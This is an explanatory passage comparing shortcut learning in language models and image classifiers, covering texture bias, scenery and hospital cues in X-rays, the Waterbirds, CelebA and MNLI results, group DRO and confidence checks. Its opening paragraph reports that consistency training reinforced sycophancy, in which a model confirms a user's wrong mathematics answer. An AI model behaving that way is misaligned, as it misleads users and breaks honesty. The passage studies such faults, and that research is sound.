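Consistency training did reinforce sycophancy, here the habit of confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which weakened in only 25% of 174 runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that stay the same across different samples and wordings, and weakens erratic ones. By that reasoning, reliance on a strong surface cue should have been a candidate for reinforcement, so the neutral result is somewhat surprising. However, that result covers only one kind of cue and is based on error rates, which don't show whether the models became more confident in the shortcut errors they kept making.

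## How do shortcuts in text differ from shortcuts in image classifiers?

Researchers developed much of the theory of shortcuts by studying image classifiers, and the main evidence for some remedies, such as last-layer retraining, also comes from images. How far those findings apply to text depends on how similar shortcuts in text are to those in images.

### Texture, scenery and hospitals

A photograph of a cat shows both its shape and the texture of its fur, and an image classifier could use either to recognise it. To find out which classifiers use, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, gave photographed objects the texture of other objects. ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on the 1.3 million labelled photographs of ImageNet, classified an image of a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence. Among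 answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. When the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the class, it chose the shape 81% of the time.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the mixed images favoured texture. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and it often contained small shapes. For example, the "texture" of a bottle was a picture of many bottles. People also answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

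Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut each image into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76% after the same shuffling. But shuffling was the stronger treatment. By the researchers' own measures, it left less than a fifth of the shape, while smoothing left about half of the texture. The experiment shows that ResNet-50 needs local shape, but the network may also use texture a good deal. With a modern training recipe, the same network kept 62% after shuffling, so much of the weakness came from the original training.

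Image classifiers can also use scenery as a cue. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place. It mislabelled 19.06% of the photographs from familiar sites and 41.04% of those from new sites. Cropping the photographs to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so the scenery outside the crop can't be the only cause of the gap. Lighting and camera angle also differ between sites, and a crop still contains a little background.

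Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new scans from the same hospitals and 0.815 on scans from a third system, in Indiana.

At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the scans had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. Ranking scans by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the scans from these two systems, so the images contained the information needed for this shortcut.

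The network's AUROC of 0.931 was inflated because the test scans came from a mixture of hospitals, and knowing the hospital helped it predict the right answer. On scans from a single hospital, where that knowledge is no help, its AUROC was 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, so it was not actually worse in Indiana. A cue can inflate a language model's score on an ordinary test set in much the same way.

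Zech and colleagues confirmed this by varying how strongly the hospital system predicted pneumonia. They drew 10,000 patients from each of the two systems, Mount Sinai and NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both systems had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

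These cases fit the definition of a shortcut already given for text, which Geirhos and colleagues illustrated mostly with images in 2020. The usual training objective is also the same in both fields, and models in both score high enough on data resembling their training data to hide the problem.

### One method on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the most direct comparison, with two image datasets and one text dataset:

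- Waterbirds, which they built themselves, asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto water and 95% of the landbirds onto land.
- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and the cue was gender.
- In MNLI, the cue was the word "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" in the hypothesis.

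They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the text. The table gives the results of standard training.

| Dataset | Rarest group in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land (1.2%) | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | Blond men (0.9%) | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MNLI | Entailment with a negation word (0.7%) | 82.5% | 65.7% |

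The error rate in the worst group was about 15 times the average on Waterbirds, 11 times on CelebA and twice on MNLI. These figures don't show that text is safer, because the datasets also differ in the strength of the cue, the number of labels and the difficulty of the task. A different cue in MNLI led BERT to get every non-entailed passive in HANS wrong.

All three models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. As in the margin argument, they fitted the exceptions without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

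Sagawa and colleagues then tried group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss on the worst group instead of on all examples. It requires a record of each training example's label and cue. During training, it raises the weights of groups with a high loss, so that examples from those groups change the model more.

With ordinary settings, group DRO did not help on CelebA and barely helped on MNLI, because a model that has fitted every training example has no loss left to reduce in any group. Sagawa and colleagues say the same of Waterbirds, but their figures show worst-group accuracy rising from 60.0% to 76.9%. Group DRO worked far better when they kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping early or by penalising large weights. The next table compares worst-group accuracy, in percent, after they tuned these settings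 for every method.

| Dataset | Standard training | Sampling all groups equally | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling helped a great deal on both image datasets but not at all on MNLI, where the model apparently fitted the rare group but did worse on the others. A strong penalty on large weights made group DRO much more effective on the images but did not help BERT. These differences were measured with only one text dataset and one language model, which isn't enough to show that text is the reason. Results also vary between text datasets. For example, last-layer retraining helped BERT on CivilComments but not on HANS.

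The remaining contrasts rest mostly on separate studies of each field, and some of them on argument alone.

### Scenes and scanners, writers and annotators

Cues in images often come from the scene or the equipment. Cows usually stand on grass, and radiology technicians at different hospitals place different metal markers in the corner of an X-ray. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the inpatient wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only after a network had distinguished the two departments' images with 100% accuracy.

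The best-known cues in natural language inference (NLI) are annotation artifacts left by crowd workers who wrote sentences to fit a label, whereas chest X-rays are not made to fit a diagnosis.

The contrast holds for these datasets, but people's habits affect image data too. People prefer to photograph well-lit, centred subjects, which is one reason Beery and colleagues chose automatic cameras. The X-ray labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist had only mentioned it as a possibility. Part of the difference in pneumonia rates between the hospitals may therefore come from how people wrote and labelled the reports.

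Conversely, some cues in text work like a hospital's metal marker on X-rays. The LaTeX notation that made Tülu 3 use a Python library mainly indicated which training dataset a problem resembled.

### Can one cut the cue out?

A researcher who has a mask of a bird's outline can put the bird in front of any background without changing the correct label. Sagawa and colleagues used this method to balance the Waterbirds test set, with as many waterbirds on land as on water. They point out that they couldn't produce extra examples of the rare groups for CelebA or MNLI.

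*Noise or Signal* (2020) measures image classifiers' reliance on backgrounds by comparing their accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and onto random backgrounds. Both sets contain pasted objects, so traces of the editing can't explain the difference. Models could also classify images from the background alone. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places objects on plain black, plain white or random noise to test what a model can recognise without a scene.

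The word "not" can't be cut out of a sentence the way a shortcut feature can be cut out of an image, because removing it can change the correct label. Saying in general which edits leave a label unchanged would require a full causal model of language, and Eisenstein doubts that anyone could write one down.

The difference also affects remedies. Some methods erase information about a cue from a network's internal representations. Joshi and colleagues found that these methods work for an irrelevant cue, such as "!!" at the end of a hypothesis, but considerably reduce performance when the model needs the cue, as with negation. This is evidence that it matters whether a cue can be separated from information the model needs, although the study compared two kinds of text cue rather than text and images.

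Some image cues can't be separated from the rest of the image either. Gender can't be removed from a photograph of a face without changing the rest of it. Burgert and colleagues object to the elephant-skinned cat because nobody had properly separated texture from shape. Removing the metal marker from an X-ray would not hide which hospital it came from. Zech and colleagues divided NIH scans into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough for the network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Some text cues, such as a director's name in a film review, are easy to remove. Backgrounds are unusually easy to separate from the rest of an image, and much of the research on images has used them.

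### When the cue is fair evidence

In the Waterbirds dataset, the background is irrelevant to the label because a waterbird on land is still a waterbird. Negation is part of a sentence's meaning, so an ideal model has to use it. The two fields are more alike than these examples make them seem.

Outside the benchmark, habitat is evidence of what an animal is, especially in a blurred photograph taken at night. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note in their 2020 paper, but they cope much better than classifiers when those surroundings are missing. Texture is even more like negation than habitat is. Fur is part of what makes a cat look like a cat, and a classifier goes wrong when it treats fur as the whole definition. Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers for satellite images rely more on texture than classifiers for ordinary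 photographs do, which may be sensible for telling a forest from a field.

Chest drains, the cue in Kina and Petersen's X-rays, are a harder case because a drain does indicate a collapsed lung, and may do so at every hospital. A network that detects drains could pass a test at a new hospital and still be of little use, since the patients who most need a diagnosis don't have a drain yet. Zech and colleagues mention this risk but did not test it. The hypothesis-only classifier that did well on GPT-4's version of SNLI is a similar case in text.

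Text and images both contain some cues that a model should ignore and others that it should use along with other evidence. Nobody seems to have counted how common each kind is in either.

### What makes a cue easy to learn

A background usually covers more of the picture than an object does, which gives it an advantage as a cue. Hermann and colleagues tested the effect of size with images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. The network relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle's availability was four times the square's, this bias persisted even if the circle's colour was the less reliable guide.

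The word "not" lacks the advantage of size, since it takes up only one place in a sentence. But a shortcut in an image can be small too. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each training image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Within each class, the changed pixel had the same colour and position in every image. Training on these images reduced ResNet-18's accuracy on unaltered test images from 94.01% to 15.56%, where guessing would give 10%.

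In text, pretraining helps determine which features are easy to learn, because it teaches a language model grammar that the model can then connect to a label. Image classifiers are commonly pretrained too, and the networks used by Sagawa, Beery, Zech and their colleagues were all pretrained on ImageNet. But ImageNet pretraining teaches a network to sort photographs into classes, so it can itself lead the network to rely on texture or background. This difference between the fields is plausible, but none of these experiments measured it by varying the type of pretraining in both.

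Language pretraining also has limits. Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large, after fine-tuning on MNLI, correctly classified 93.6% of the non-entailed MNLI pairs with high word overlap but only 56.2% of the non-entailed pairs in HANS.

Pretraining gives little protection against a perfectly reliable cue in either images or text. Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned it on the altered ones. The network still came to depend on the pixel, even though it had already learned the task. DistilBERT also came to depend on the planted quotation mark, despite its pretraining on ordinary text.

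The contrast is weaker for models that learn from images and text together. In Burgert and colleagues' comparison, these models came closest to people in how much they relied on shape, texture and colour. That is encouraging, but the comparison did not test backgrounds or hospital markers, which can still mislead a model that uses shape as people do.

### A label or a whole answer

An image classifier misled by a cue picks the wrong label from a fixed list, which has two labels in Waterbirds and 1,000 in ImageNet. In a chat model, a cue in the prompt can change what the model does, such as whether it writes code, refuses or contradicts the user.

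Shortcuts are harder to study in chat models because their output is free text. Group DRO needs to sort examples by label and cue, and free text has no short list of labels. Deciding whether a free-text answer is a failure also takes judgement, whereas anyone can check whether a classifier's output was "waterbird". These are arguments about method, and no experiment discussed here gives the same cue to both a classifier and a model that writes freely, so none measures how much the form of the output matters.

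Both text and image models can choose from a fixed list or write free text. BERT and ResNet-50 both choose from a fixed list, while models that describe pictures write free text. In their 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues cite an early example of a shortcut in captioning, in which a network could produce a plausible caption for an image without using the image.

### Confidence in pictures and in words

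If an image classifier's classes are too fine, researchers can combine them by adding their probabilities. Burgert and colleagues, for example, did this with all the relevant ImageNet classes to get a single probability for "cat".

A low probability for a generated sentence doesn't mean the same thing as a low probability for an image class, so comparing the two would be misleading. A language model assigns a probability to each token, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of these. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 95% each therefore has a probability of only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. There may also be many other ways to say the same thing, and their probabilities can't be added up because nobody can list them all. Chat models can also state their certainty in words, which an ordinary image classifier can't do.

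In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced striking examples of confident errors by image classifiers. They started from random images, altered them slightly and kept any image that a classifier rated as more likely to belong to some class than it had rated any earlier image. After 5,000 rounds with patterned images, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 88%, and many images reached 99.99%, although people couldn't recognise the supposed object. When each pixel varied independently, the median was only 22% after 20,000 rounds.

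Some of the images contained recognisable cues, such as orange and blue for a starfish in water, or red stitching on white for a baseball. Removing some copies of a repeated element often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. But the researchers selected these images for high confidence, just as SURF selects prompts for bad answers, so the figures don't show how confident a classifier is in its ordinary mistakes. An unrecognisable image also has no correct class, so it isn't a proper test for a shortcut.

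Jones and colleagues ran the same confidence check on three image datasets as on MNLI and CivilComments, which allows a fairer comparison. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell as they withheld more low-confidence answers, so the classifier's most confident answers in that group were the least reliable. Results were mixed on Waterbirds and a set of chest X-rays. The CivilComments results were closer to those two than to MNLI, so whether the data is text or images doesn't alone predict whether a confidence check will help.

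When Jones and colleagues instead trained the models with group DRO, withholding uncertain answers improved accuracy in every group. Correcting the models' reliance on the cue evidently also made their confidence more useful, at least when the researchers knew the cue and had labelled it in the training data.
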